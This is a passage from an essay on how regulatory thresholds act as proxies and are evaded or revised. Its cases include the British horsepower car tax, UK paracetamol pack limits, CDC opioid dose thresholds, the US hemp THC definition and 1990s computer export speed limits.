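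The committee had also proposed an investigation into revising the formula. Hansard (1924) records that in October 1924 the minister was still asking motoring organisations whether experts should consider a revision. Most of the argument was about petrol, although adding the stroke to the formula would have met the engineers' complaint without the need to define motor spirit.

In 1928 an MP told the government that 920,000 vehicle owners and users had signed a petition about the tax. He proposed cutting it to 2s 6d per horsepower, an eighth of the existing rate, and adding sixpence a gallon on petrol, which he said would raise a similar amount (Hansard (1928)).

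The government introduced a petrol duty but kept the horsepower tax. By January 1934 a gallon of petrol cost about 1s 6d, of which 8d was tax. Collecting a fuel duty had evidently become possible, or at least worth the trouble, so the main argument from 1920 and 1924 no longer held. Bennett later said that manufacturers had asked a Chancellor to drop the horsepower tax, but that the Chancellor had kept it and raised the petrol duty. After that, he said, they were reluctant to suggest a new tax in case the government added it to the old one.

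Manufacturers also had reasons to like the tax. It fell heavily on American cars, which had large, wide-bored engines, and a 33⅓% import duty gave British firms further protection. When the government announced a change in 1944, one MP said that the manufacturers naturally favoured the old tax because it gave them "magnificent protection" (Hansard (1944)). Firms had also built their model ranges around the tax classes. By 1936 Morris sold eight models rated from 8 to 25 horsepower, and buyers had learned to compare "Eights" with "Tens".

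Chancellors changed the rate more readily than the measure. Starting in 1935, Neville Chamberlain cut it from £1 to 15 shillings per horsepower, hoping to help exports. In 1939 Sir John Simon announced an increase to 25 shillings to help pay for rearmament, and said the earlier cut had not produced the hoped-for exports of powerful cars.

### Two replacements in two years

By October 1945 the government had stopped defending the formula. Hansard (1945) records the new Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, telling MPs that "The cylinder bore, like other bores, has no friends." He adopted his predecessor's plan to tax displacement at £1 per 100 cubic centimetres (cc), which would raise about the same revenue. He still refused to move the tax to fuel, because heavy road users would pay more, and rebates for them would be hard to run and would feed the black market.

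Manufacturers disagreed about how wide the tax bands should be. Wide bands would encourage firms to build fewer models in larger numbers. But a car with an engine just above the bottom of a wide band would be taxed as much as one with a considerably larger engine, so some firms would have had to redesign their cars. Sir Gifford Fox, speaking for the Nuffield group, which included Morris, backed steps of 100 cc for this reason (Hansard). In the same debate, motoring organisations proposed a third option, a £5 registration fee plus an extra threepence a gallon on petrol.

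The displacement tax applied to new cars from January 1947. It removed the incentive to build engines with narrow cylinders but still taxed large engines more heavily, and manufacturers had turned against it before it took effect. Dalton was asked in December 1946 to postpone it, and he replied that he could not "keep pace with the changing views of the motor manufacturers" (Hansard (1946)).

Six months later Dalton gave way. Britain badly needed export earnings after the war, and many overseas buyers wanted larger cars than the tax encouraged firms to build for the home market. The manufacturers had at last agreed that they wanted a flat fee for every car. Dalton accepted the argument for separating car design from taxation and set the fee at £10 from January 1948. The owner of a large new car would now pay no more than the owner of a small one, so the tax no longer attempted to reflect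 road wear or wealth. To recover some of the lost revenue, he doubled the purchase tax on cars costing more than £1,000.

He could afford the change because it covered only cars first registered since January 1947. Including older cars would have cost £5.5 million a year, he said in Hansard (1947), and would not have influenced the design of future ones. Owners of older cars kept paying by horsepower, on the understanding that their number would shrink. In 1952 the government proposed a flat £12 10s for all cars. According to Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly*, the opposition objected that this would raise the tax on old cars below 10 horsepower, and the owners of small old cars won a concession.

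The horsepower tax survived for decades while its critics had not agreed on a replacement that would protect the revenue. It ended soon after they agreed on one, when the government cared more about exports than about protecting the home market. Britain continued to tax cars throughout, though it changed the basis of the tax twice.

### Motorcycles and lawnmowers in the United States

American emission rules use displacement for a narrower purpose. EPA sorts highway motorcycles into classes below 170 cc, from 170 to 279 cc, and from 280 cc upwards, then limits their exhaust emissions, which manufacturers have to test. Because the tests measure pollution directly, displacement is a proxy only for how clean an engine of that size can reasonably be, given its cost and the space available for emission controls.

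This makes a poor fit less serious than it was under the British tax. EPA's 2008 rule for small engines allows lawnmower engines below 225 cc to emit up to 10 grams of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, and larger ones up to 8 grams. A manufacturer that shrinks an engine from 226 cc to 224 cc still has to meet a limit, though a somewhat looser one.

EPA's first motorcycle standards, which began with the 1978 model year, exempted anything below 50 cc, so a small scooter could pollute heavily without breaking a federal limit. In 2004 EPA corrected this by removing the exemption, starting with the 2006 model year. It kept engine displacement as the measure.

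### South Korea's tax per cubic centimetre

South Korea still taxes private cars by displacement. Owners pay 80 won a year per cc for engines up to 1,000 cc, 140 won up to 1,600 cc and 200 won above that, before a 30% education surcharge and discounts for older cars. The rate applies to the engine's full displacement, so the tax jumps at each threshold. The tax on a 1,600 cc car is 224,000 won, while the tax on a 1,601 cc car would be 320,200 won.

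American carmakers complained that the higher rates fell on the large engines typical of their cars. Under the trade agreement between the two countries, which took effect in 2012, South Korea reduced its top rate from 220 won to 200 and merged five bands into three. It also promised not to adopt new displacement taxes or widen the differences between the existing rates. South Korea continued to tax cars by engine size and kept most of the revenue.

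Domestic critics object that displacement no longer tracks a car's value. Turbochargers let a small engine deliver the power of a larger one, much as longer strokes did in Britain, so the tax on an expensive imported saloon can be the same as on a family car at half the price. Electric cars widen this gap between tax and value because they have no displacement and are taxed at a flat 100,000 won whatever their price. Britain adopted the same solution in 1920.

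These critics mostly want a tax based on price or some other measure, and few argue for having no car tax. In September 2023, after a public consultation favoured the change, the president's office recommended that ministries move away from displacement. A tax based on price would raise the bill for many electric cars, whose buyers the government was subsidising at the time. It would also be harder to administer, because a car's value falls every year while its displacement stays fixed.

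## Do drug dose limits work when people can get around them?

A limit on the size of a pack of pills is easier to get around than the British horsepower formula was, because a shopper can walk to another shop, while carmakers had to design new engines. How much that matters depends on whose behaviour the limit is meant to affect, and on what happens to people who exceed it.

Three drug limits differ in how easily people can get around them. Britain limits the size of packs of paracetamol, the painkiller Americans call acetaminophen, so someone who wants more has to buy another pack. A US guideline on opioid painkillers asked doctors to stop and think before exceeding certain doses. Under the US definition of hemp, a product with too much of one compound is an illegal drug.

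### Paracetamol and the second shop

Paracetamol is safe at normal doses, but an overdose can cause fatal liver damage. In September 1998, the UK government limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops, but customers could still buy more than one pack.

Critics immediately predicted that the rules would have a limited effect because people could buy multiple packs (Cranney, Cranney and Stubbs, 1998, *Limitation of over the counter sales of paracetamol*). They also cited research that had found no single measure that reduced suicide.

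The government had not assumed that the limit would rule out large purchases. Patients interviewed after overdoses had often said they acted on impulse and took what was already in the house. Smaller packs leave less medicine in a typical home, and anyone who wants more has to go out and buy it. Suicidal crises are often short, so even a brief delay can give someone time to reconsider or get help.

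Later interviews supported the assumption about impulse. Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, reported on 60 patients treated at an Oxford hospital. Half had acted within an hour of first seriously considering an overdose, and a quarter within 15 minutes. The limit protects people who plan ahead much less, but only seven of the 60 had been considering an overdose for more than a week.

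Almost all the patients said smaller packs would not have stopped them from overdosing. But smaller packs can make an overdose less dangerous without preventing it, so this is weaker evidence against the limit than it seems. Hospital visits for non-fatal paracetamol overdoses did not fall in Oxford after 1998, so any benefit would have to be less severe overdoses or fewer deaths.

### Did the pack limit save lives?

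The most favourable evidence comes from *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013). The study used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a law and compares it with what happened afterwards. It covered England and Wales from 1993 to 2009, with 23 quarters before the change and 45 after, and counted deaths from paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol, that coroners had recorded as suicide or of undetermined intent.

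There were about 17 fewer deaths per quarter than the earlier trend predicted (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), or 765 fewer over 11¼ years, a reduction of 43%. Including accidental poisonings raised the estimate to 990.

These figures depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the law. Deaths had been rising before 1998, and the main estimate assumes that they would have kept rising. When Hawton and colleagues assumed no further increase, the estimated reduction was 35%. They also ran the analysis with the change dated to January 1998, when manufacturers began to alter their packs. Deaths were still significantly lower after that date, but the analysis no longer showed a sudden drop.

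Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, had already questioned whether the law was the cause. They found a similar drop in paracetamol deaths, from 8.8 per million people in 1997 to 5.3 in 2004, but deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell in much the same way. Antidepressants are the better comparison because they were available only on prescription and the pack limits did not apply to them, whereas the government had limited aspirin packs too.

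In a commentary published alongside that study, Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, noted that average deaths had fallen from 212 a year to 154. They thought readers could be forgiven for finding the sceptical conclusion puzzling. But a fall after a law does not show that the law caused it, which was Morgan and colleagues' point. (Gunnell later co-wrote the favourable 2013 study.)

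To address this problem, Hawton and colleagues adjusted for deaths from other drugs, which barely changed their result. Those deaths had fallen by 25%, without a sudden drop in 1998. Under a cruder correction, which assumes paracetamol deaths would have fallen by 25% anyway, the law accounts for the remaining 18 percentage points, or roughly 320 fewer deaths instead of 765.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Studies in Scotland, which had the same limits, found no effect on deaths. In 2001, Ireland introduced smaller packs than Britain's and allowed only one per sale, but Gunnell and colleagues found no major difference in overdose size between the two countries. People who overdosed in Ireland generally took the contents of more packs, which raises doubts about how strictly shops followed the one-pack rule.

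The limit was supposed to work by making overdoses smaller. *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, an earlier study by Hawton's group, found that large paracetamol overdoses fell by 20% in the second and third years after the law. A general decline in suicide would not obviously explain this, because it would not obviously make non-fatal overdoses smaller. The limit therefore probably saved lives, although how many is uncertain.

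### Closing the leak

The government has kept the pack limits and used voluntary measures to discourage multiple purchases. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tells shops to sell no more than two packs at a time. Its *Best practice guidance on the sale of medicines for pain relief* calls this a reasonable balance between a customer's immediate need and the risk of stockpiling or impulsive overdose. Shops can program their tills to block the sale of a third pack.

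A few discount retailers ignored the MHRA's guidance. The agency acknowledged in *September 2016 multiple sales of analgesic containing in retail outlets* (2016) that it could not act against them because the guidance lacked the force of law.

In 2024 the MHRA considered smaller packs and rejected them because people can buy more than one, according to a health minister's written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Paracetamol* (2026). This is a good reason to doubt that smaller packs would help, and the Irish results support that doubt. It is also a reason to limit the number of packs per sale by law. The minister said the MHRA was exploring legislation against excessive sales, and the president of the Royal College of Pharmacy welcomed this in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA is ‘exploring legislative actions’ to restrict paracetamol sales, says health minister*.

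Australia adopted its own limits on paracetamol pack sizes in February 2025. It is too early to evaluate them fully, according to *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a study of poisonings in New South Wales.

### Fifty and ninety milligrams

Opioid prescriptions in the United States quadrupled between 1999 and 2010, and overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose about as much. In 2016 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline advising primary care doctors on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. The guideline did not cover cancer treatment or end-of-life care.

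Opioids differ in strength, so the CDC guideline measured doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME). A doctor multiplies each drug's daily dose by a conversion factor. For example, the factor for oxycodone is 1.5, so 60 milligrams a day counts as 90 MME. The CDC advised doctors to use special caution at 50 MME a day or more and to have a strong justification at 90 or more, according to *The impact of opioid prescribing guidelines on opioid dispensation*, a review of such guidelines.

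MME has obvious faults as a proxy. The conversion factors are estimates, patients respond differently, and experts have no single standard formula. Risk also rises continuously with dose. *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the 2016 advice, cites studies of chronic pain patients that compared higher doses with doses below 20 MME. Overdose risk was 1.9 to 4.6 times as high at 50 to 100 MME, and 2.0 to 8.9 times as high at 100 MME or more. Researchers chose those cut points for convenience, and the studies identified no dose below which the risk disappears.

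A caution point can still be useful despite these faults, because the doctor is only meant to check whether a higher dose is worth the risk for a particular patient, and can decide that it is. Checking at around 50 MME also made sense because trials found little additional pain relief above that dose.

### How advice became a limit

Other organisations found the numbers easier to adopt than the judgment meant to accompany them. A pharmacy's computer can check whether a prescription exceeds 90 MME, but not whether the doctor has a good reason for it.

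Some of the resulting rules left room for judgment. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, told its drug plans that, starting in 2019, pharmacists should contact the prescriber when a patient's total reached 90 MME. It also let plans block prescriptions at 200 MME or more. Washington State, which published a 120 MME warning threshold in 2007, requires a pain specialist to agree before a doctor raises a long-term dose above that level.

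Other rules were less flexible. In 2018 Walmart announced that its pharmacies would limit first prescriptions for acute pain to seven days and 50 MME a day. About half of the states also limited these prescriptions to seven days or less, and many insurers and pharmacies had similar policies. The 2016 dose recommendation was for chronic pain, but Walmart applied the number to acute pain.

Quality scores added subtler pressure. Medicare published the share of patients without cancer who received high-dose opioids, according to *Opioid prescriptions among the World Trade Center Health Program population*, which compares its own patients with Medicare's. Such a score counts patients the same whether or not their doctors have justified the dose, so the easiest way to improve it is to lower doses, even if patients don't benefit.

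The CDC later said that doctors had cut doses rapidly or stopped them abruptly without the patient's agreement, and that some had dismissed patients altogether. Insurers and others had also applied the thresholds rigidly, sometimes to cancer patients whom the guideline had excluded. Dowell and colleagues write that these actions contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal, psychological distress, overdose and suicidal behaviour, but do not estimate how many patients were harmed.

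The damage was worst where people used the guideline's dose thresholds to force existing patients onto lower doses, because the thresholds were meant for deciding whether to increase a dose. A patient who has taken 120 MME for years faces different risks, since the body has adapted to the drug and a sudden cut can be dangerous. So evidence against raising a dose to 120 MME is weak evidence for forcing such a patient below 90.

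The CDC called all this misapplication because its advice had been voluntary. That is fair, but the agency was judging its own work. It had put both numbers in the text of a formal recommendation, where insurers were likely to look for a rule.

The advice probably did some good as well. Opioid prescribing had been falling since 2012, and high-dose prescribing fell faster after the guideline came out. The timing doesn't prove that the guideline caused the faster decline, and the decline was a benefit only if doctors withdrew the right prescriptions.

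### What the 2022 revision changed

Experts who advised the CDC on the revision worried that readers would treat any number in a main recommendation as an absolute limit, but they still thought doctors needed benchmarks. The CDC therefore removed the numbers from the recommendation and now advises doctors to avoid raising doses to levels where the extra benefit is likely to be small compared with the risk. It kept 50 MME in the supporting text as a point at which to pause and reassess, and dropped the separate caution at 90 MME.

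The revision also included a separate recommendation for patients already taking opioids. Under it, doctors should weigh the risks of both reducing and continuing a dose, and should not stop treatment abruptly unless there are signs of a life-threatening problem, such as an impending overdose.

These changes addressed the main complaints, but the CDC could revise only its own document. States, insurers and pharmacies that had set their own limits each had to decide whether to change them. In the new guideline, the CDC still warns doctors to check their state's rules on MME thresholds.

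### Hemp and the weight of a gummy

The US hemp limit began as a way of classifying plants. In 1976 the botanists Ernest Small and Arthur Cronquist divided cannabis into two subspecies, one grown mainly for fibre and seed and the other mainly for its intoxicating effect. They drew the line at 0.3% delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating compound, in the dried young leaves of fairly mature plants. They acknowledged that the figure was arbitrary.

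The 2018 Farm Bill removed hemp from the federal list of controlled drugs and defined it as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight, an existing threshold devised for leaves. The definition also covered extracts and other products made from the plant, so the threshold applied to sweets as well.

A percentage says little about the dose in a product unless its weight is also known. Each gram can contain 3 milligrams of THC at 0.3%, so, ignoring moisture:

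THC allowed (mg) = 3 × weight (g)

| Product | Weight | THC allowed at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| One gummy | 4 g | 12 mg |
| Packet of ten gummies | 40 g | 120 mg |
| Chocolate bar | 50 g | 150 mg |

Several states that license cannabis shops treat 5 or 10 milligrams of THC as one serving, so a single legal gummy could be intoxicating. Manufacturers could also meet the limit by making a gummy heavier. A 2-gram gummy with 10 milligrams of THC is 0.5% THC and fails the test. Adding 2 grams of sugar and gelatine lowers that to 0.25%, so the gummy passes, but it affects the person who eats it just as much.

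The definition also allowed some intoxicating products because it counted only delta-9 THC. Producers could sell flower rich in THCA, which turns into THC when heated, or products containing delta-8 THC, a related intoxicant. Kevin Sabet, who runs the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana, said in *THC ban takes effect in days* (Reed, 2026) that Congress had never meant to legalize intoxicating products and that the industry had exploited a drafting error.

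### From a percentage to a milligram limit

Congress changed the definition of hemp in November 2025, in the legislation that ended a government shutdown. The 0.3% limit will apply to total THC, including THCA. Finished products will also have a limit of 0.4 milligrams per container, which covers THC and other cannabinoids with similar effects.

The new limit is tied much more closely to the risk. Padding a product no longer helps, and neither does dividing it into smaller servings, because the limit covers the whole container. A single 5-milligram gummy contains more than 12 times the limit. Someone could still buy several containers, as with paracetamol, but would need 13 to get 5 milligrams.

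Reed reports that the new limit may also rule out some oils that contain mainly CBD, a cannabis compound that does not intoxicate, and only traces of THC. In a bottle holding 30 grams of oil, 0.4 milligrams of THC is about 0.0013%, or 1/225 of the old percentage limit. In December 2025, a month after signing the law, President Trump told his administration to work with Congress to preserve access to appropriate CBD products.

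Products over the limit may fall under federal drug laws, and possessing them could be a crime even in states that allow their sale. An oil with half a milligram of THC and a packet of gummies with 100 milligrams both lose their legal status as hemp.

Most of the restrictions were due to begin in November 2026, but on September 2 Trump signed a delay that moved them to December 11 (Hasse, 2026, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). One part took effect on November 12, when products with cannabinoids that the plant cannot naturally produce lost their status as hemp (Angell, 2026, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*). As of December 3, the remaining restrictions were still due to begin on December 11, with no grace period for products already in shops.

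The main industry group, the U.S. Hemp Roundtable, says the new rules would eliminate 95% of the products in its market and more than 200,000 jobs. These figures come from a group with a stake in the outcome. It supports age restrictions, accurate labels and limits on THC content, so it is not calling for no law at all.

Cannabis Business Times' *US Senators Finalize Plan to Rescue Hemp Products From Ban* (2026) covers a bill from Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar that would regulate hemp products instead of banning them. Their Hemp Guardrails Act would set a minimum age of 21, require independent testing and ban smokable hemp flower. It would also raise the percentage limit on THC to 1%. That limit alone would allow 40 milligrams of THC in a 4-gram gummy, so the protection would have to come from the bill's other rules. The bill was introduced on November 17 and then went to a Senate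 committee.

### When a caution point becomes a verdict

The paracetamol limit is the easiest to evade, but it is also the most likely to have achieved its purpose. Many of the people it was meant to protect were acting on impulse and did not look for a way around it. The hemp limit applied to manufacturers, who had time to study the definition and a financial reason to design products that met it. The limit could still separate fibre crops from marijuana plants, but it failed to keep intoxicating products out of ordinary shops. Easy evasion therefore matters more when the people being regulated can plan ahead.

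The opioid thresholds had a different problem. They were reasonable as a signal to look more closely, but insurers, pharmacies and some doctors used them to decide what dose a patient could have. The worked example of 1,000 firms shows why the same threshold can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. The threshold caught 60 firms, 44 of them harmless, and examining all 60 cost 60 million. Suppose the regulator closed the firms instead, and closing a harmless one destroyed 20 million of value. Closing the 44 harmless firms would cost 880 million, and the dangerous firms below the threshold would still do 200 million of harm. The total of 1,080 million would be worse than having no law, even though the threshold is just as accurate.

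The same caution applies to a compute threshold, which is easier to defend as a first filter for AI models than as a finding that a model is dangerous.

Treating a threshold as the boundary between safe and dangerous doses also causes mistakes below it. Dowell and colleagues cite a study of veterans with chronic pain in which the median prescribed dose among those who died of an opioid overdose was 60 MME, so more than half of them were below 90. A doctor who treated 90 as that boundary would have had no reason to worry about those patients.

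## What became of the computer speed limits in export law?

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. A computer that was fast in 1998 was slow a few years later, whereas a dangerous dose of paracetamol is much the same now as it was then. Between 1993 and 2002, presidents raised the speed limit seven times, to almost a thousand times its original level. Congress's auditors repeatedly found that nobody had properly worked out how the increases would affect national security.

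### Speed as a measure of military usefulness

Officials set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure the Commerce Department began using in 1991. Manufacturers calculated the figure from a computer's design without testing the machine, as with Britain's horsepower formula. It therefore gave a theoretical peak rather than the speed at which the computer would run a particular program.

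Peak speed was a plausible proxy for military usefulness because weapons designers rely on simulation. A faster computer lets them finish a study sooner and attempt some studies that a slower one cannot handle. In a report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) add that a country with data from past nuclear tests can use simulation to replace some further tests, which also helps it hide its progress. Speed was also a practical choice because, before the 1990s, only a few supercomputers existed and American firms had built almost all of them.

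Computing speed was never a close proxy for military risk. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter plane, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, which was slower than many computers that later needed no licence. A country without nuclear test data could probably build only simple nuclear weapons, which can be designed on a personal computer, so it would gain little from a supercomputer. Many computers above the limit did civilian work such as weather forecasting.

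The limit also went out of date quickly. In 1992 an exporter needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

### Seven increases

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. It required no licences for exports to the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and essentially banned exports to the fourth, which included Iran and Iraq. Later arguments were mostly about the third tier, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Until 2000, military buyers in those countries faced a lower speed limit than civilian buyers.

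| Announced | Limit in MTOPS (third tier from 1996) | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | 1,500 | New technology and a wider range of uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Computers up to 7,000 MTOPS were, or soon would be, too common to control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Very rapid technological change had made such computers widely available |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Continuing technological advancement |
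| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | No meaningful standard for control remained |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002 |

The explanations for raising the limits were often brief. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration rule that put the February 2000 increase into effect, cited "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". The bureau used the same words for the next increase in October.

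The government set several of the limits just above the speed of a product that manufacturers expected to sell soon. In 1999 Intel estimated that computers with four and eight of its forthcoming Pentium processors would reach 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS, and the government chose limits of 6,500 and 12,300. American computer makers could therefore expect the government to raise the threshold to accommodate their products, unlike French firms, which stop growing at 49 employees to stay under one.

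### What Congress asked the President to prove

Unlicensed computers reached China and Russia after the 1996 increase, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

In November 1997 Congress tightened the rules through the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any of the reviewing departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The government also had to check on the computers after delivery.

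The President could still raise the limits, but he had to send Congress a report that covered at least three matters:

- how far computers between the old and new limits were available from other countries
- all the potential uses of military significance for computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on US national security

Changes to the computer speed limit avoided the problem that defeated EPA's greenhouse gas thresholds, because Congress had clearly given the President power to make them. The act required him to justify a change but not to get Congress's approval.

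### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), known until 2004 as the General Accounting Office, reviewed these decisions for Congress. It began with the 1996 increase, which the administration had based largely on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The researchers had concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997.

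GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study offered no empirical evidence for its claim that a computer became uncontrollable after two years on open sale. The researchers suggested that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, but did not estimate what tracking would cost. They were also supposed to assess which countries could put such computers to military use, but did not do so because the US government did not systematically collect the information.

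The administration did no threat assessment of its own. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, even though their own study had found that computers twice as fast could not be controlled. GAO also found that subsidiaries of American firms dominated the foreign market. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar export controls, so third-tier countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

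Although the Stanford forecast rested on weak evidence and its date was too early, it was right about where the market was heading. By October 1999 a computer with eight Intel processors could reach almost 9,000 MTOPS. But raising the speed limit immediately reduced licensing, from 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

The July 1999 increase was the first under the new reporting duty. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the White House had addressed foreign availability and military uses, but not the effect on national security. Instead, the White House had described how important a strong computer industry was to the country. It had also conceded that no speed limit could separate militarily useful computers from harmless ones, and that it was releasing these computers only because they were too common to control. GAO could not test that last claim because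 the White House had not defined its key terms.

A year later GAO went further and called the whole system of control ineffective. Requiring a licence for each fast machine could not stop a country from linking many slower machines, which needed no licence, into a cluster that works on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000.

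Clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers of the time, and running them without a manufacturer's software took a lot of labour. Some problems also cannot be divided among many machines. But clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers, and countries such as China and India had plenty of skilled labour.

GAO also reported that government and industry experts agreed MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not measure how quickly the parts of a computer exchange data. Specialists who met in 1997 had found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. A better formula could reduce that error, but it would not solve the problem of clusters. The Commerce Department's advisers had considered counting processors, measuring power use and adopting a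 standard benchmark, but none of these would have solved it either.

The justifications had not improved either. In August 2000 the White House mentioned 22 military applications, although a government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers with speeds of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS went worst for the government, because GAO could check the prediction behind it within months. The White House had named ten companies it expected to be producing 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002. When GAO contacted them for *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to.

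The prediction had come from the industry. A coalition of computer companies had asked for a higher limit in August 2001, and Defense officials recalled industry representatives telling them that these servers would flood the market. The Commerce Department looked at manufacturers' websites but did not formally study foreign supply. Senior officials told GAO they lacked the resources for such studies.

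The White House also said that fast computers would be of little use to countries without experience in using them. This argument didn't apply to China and Russia, which had the experience. A 2001 study by the US nuclear weapons agency had found that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers, and the new limit was 19 times as high.

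The government had replaced the measure by the next review. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both military and civilian uses, agreed on a new formula. The United States adopted it through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula measures performance in weighted teraflops, which are trillions of additions and multiplications per second on numbers at least 64 bits long, adjusted for the type of processor.

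In June 2006, GAO concluded in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* that the President had again failed to address all three matters fully when justifying the new formula, and so had not shown Congress the full implications of the change.

### The case for ending the controls

Computer companies argued that restrictions would give sales to foreign competitors without keeping the technology from anyone. They also argued that the military had come to depend on commercial technology, so export profits paid for research that strengthened national security. Some companies wanted higher limits, while others wanted the government to stop using MTOPS as a control.

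The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, went further in 2001. It argued that no single measure, MTOPS included, could capture a computer system's performance, and called for an end to export controls on these computers. This was a call for no law on computer hardware, based on a flaw in the measure. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also wanted to drop MTOPS, but thought controls on software would work better.

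There was little evidence that licensing seriously reduced the industry's sales. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year. McLoughlin and Fergusson calculated that China bought about 3% of US exports of computers and components in 2004, though controls may have held that share down, and companies cared more about China's future market than its current one.

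The argument that the controls no longer worked was much stronger, and the Commerce Department accepted a good deal of it. In its reply to the 2002 review, it quoted GAO's own earlier finding that clusters had made the controls ineffective, and added that most Wassenaar members wanted to remove computer hardware from their control list. But Commerce said it still wanted to control the computers of greatest strategic importance. It had refused to support a European proposal to abolish the MTOPS limit, partly because the 1998 defence act required the United States to use MTOPS.

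GAO found this hard to understand. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs, by the department's own figures. If the department could do nearly all its work on such machines, restricting only faster ones would protect very little.

In 2000 the Defense Department told GAO that military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous" and that a wide range of them could run on almost any computer. This helps explain why its officials saw little value in listing every use, but it also suggests that speed was a poor way to identify a military threat. In 2002 the department did not dispute GAO's findings and said it was studying other measures.

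Defense Department officials disagreed about clusters. Two senior technology offices believed that countries of concern could build clusters faster than 190,000 MTOPS, which would make the limit pointless. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the technology security office thought those countries still faced serious obstacles. An internal study in October 2001 supported the second view. It found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines. The State Department replied that this hardly mattered for weapons design, because most of that work could run on uncontrolled computers and would take only slightly longer.

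The limit's usefulness depended on which side was right about clusters. If clusters were much worse than the restricted computers, even a limit that buyers could sometimes evade might delay a weapons programme or make it more expensive. But a weapons laboratory, like a hemp manufacturer, has the time and expertise to plan around a limit.

McLoughlin and Fergusson report that some defenders of MTOPS thought "an imperfect benchmark is better than no benchmark" and valued one flexible standard for every type of computer. Demsetz's test also applies to that claim. A common standard is convenient for officials and exporters, but to justify keeping the control, its defenders also had to show that it still denied somebody a useful capability.

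### Did revision save the controls or empty them?

The law could not have worked without large increases in the speed limit. At the 1992 limit, exporters would eventually have needed licences to ship ordinary desktop computers to much of the world. The applications would have overwhelmed the licensing office, much as EPA expected greenhouse gas permits to overwhelm state regulators.

Congress kept the limits in law. When President Clinton raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, he supported ending the controls altogether, but the 1998 defence act required him to keep them. He recommended that the next administration seek repeal. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against an amendment to repeal the act's provisions on computers. The earlier increases in the limit may have helped to save the act, since companies had less reason to fight a law that required few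 licences, but the vote itself does not prove this.

The limit that survived had little practical effect. Like EPA's chromium cap, it had come to identify what was unusual, in this case computers that were fast for their time, whether or not slower ones were dangerous. A computer fast enough to help design a warhead in 1996 could still do so in 2002, when anyone could buy a better one.

The government approved nearly every application, but licensing may still have been useful, because a licence could specify where the computer must stay and how the buyer could use it. The government had to check that buyers complied, however, and in 2002 it had more than 700 checks outstanding in China. A Commerce official said that some of these were for computers that were by then too slow to need controlling. A check could confirm where a computer was, but not how it was being used.

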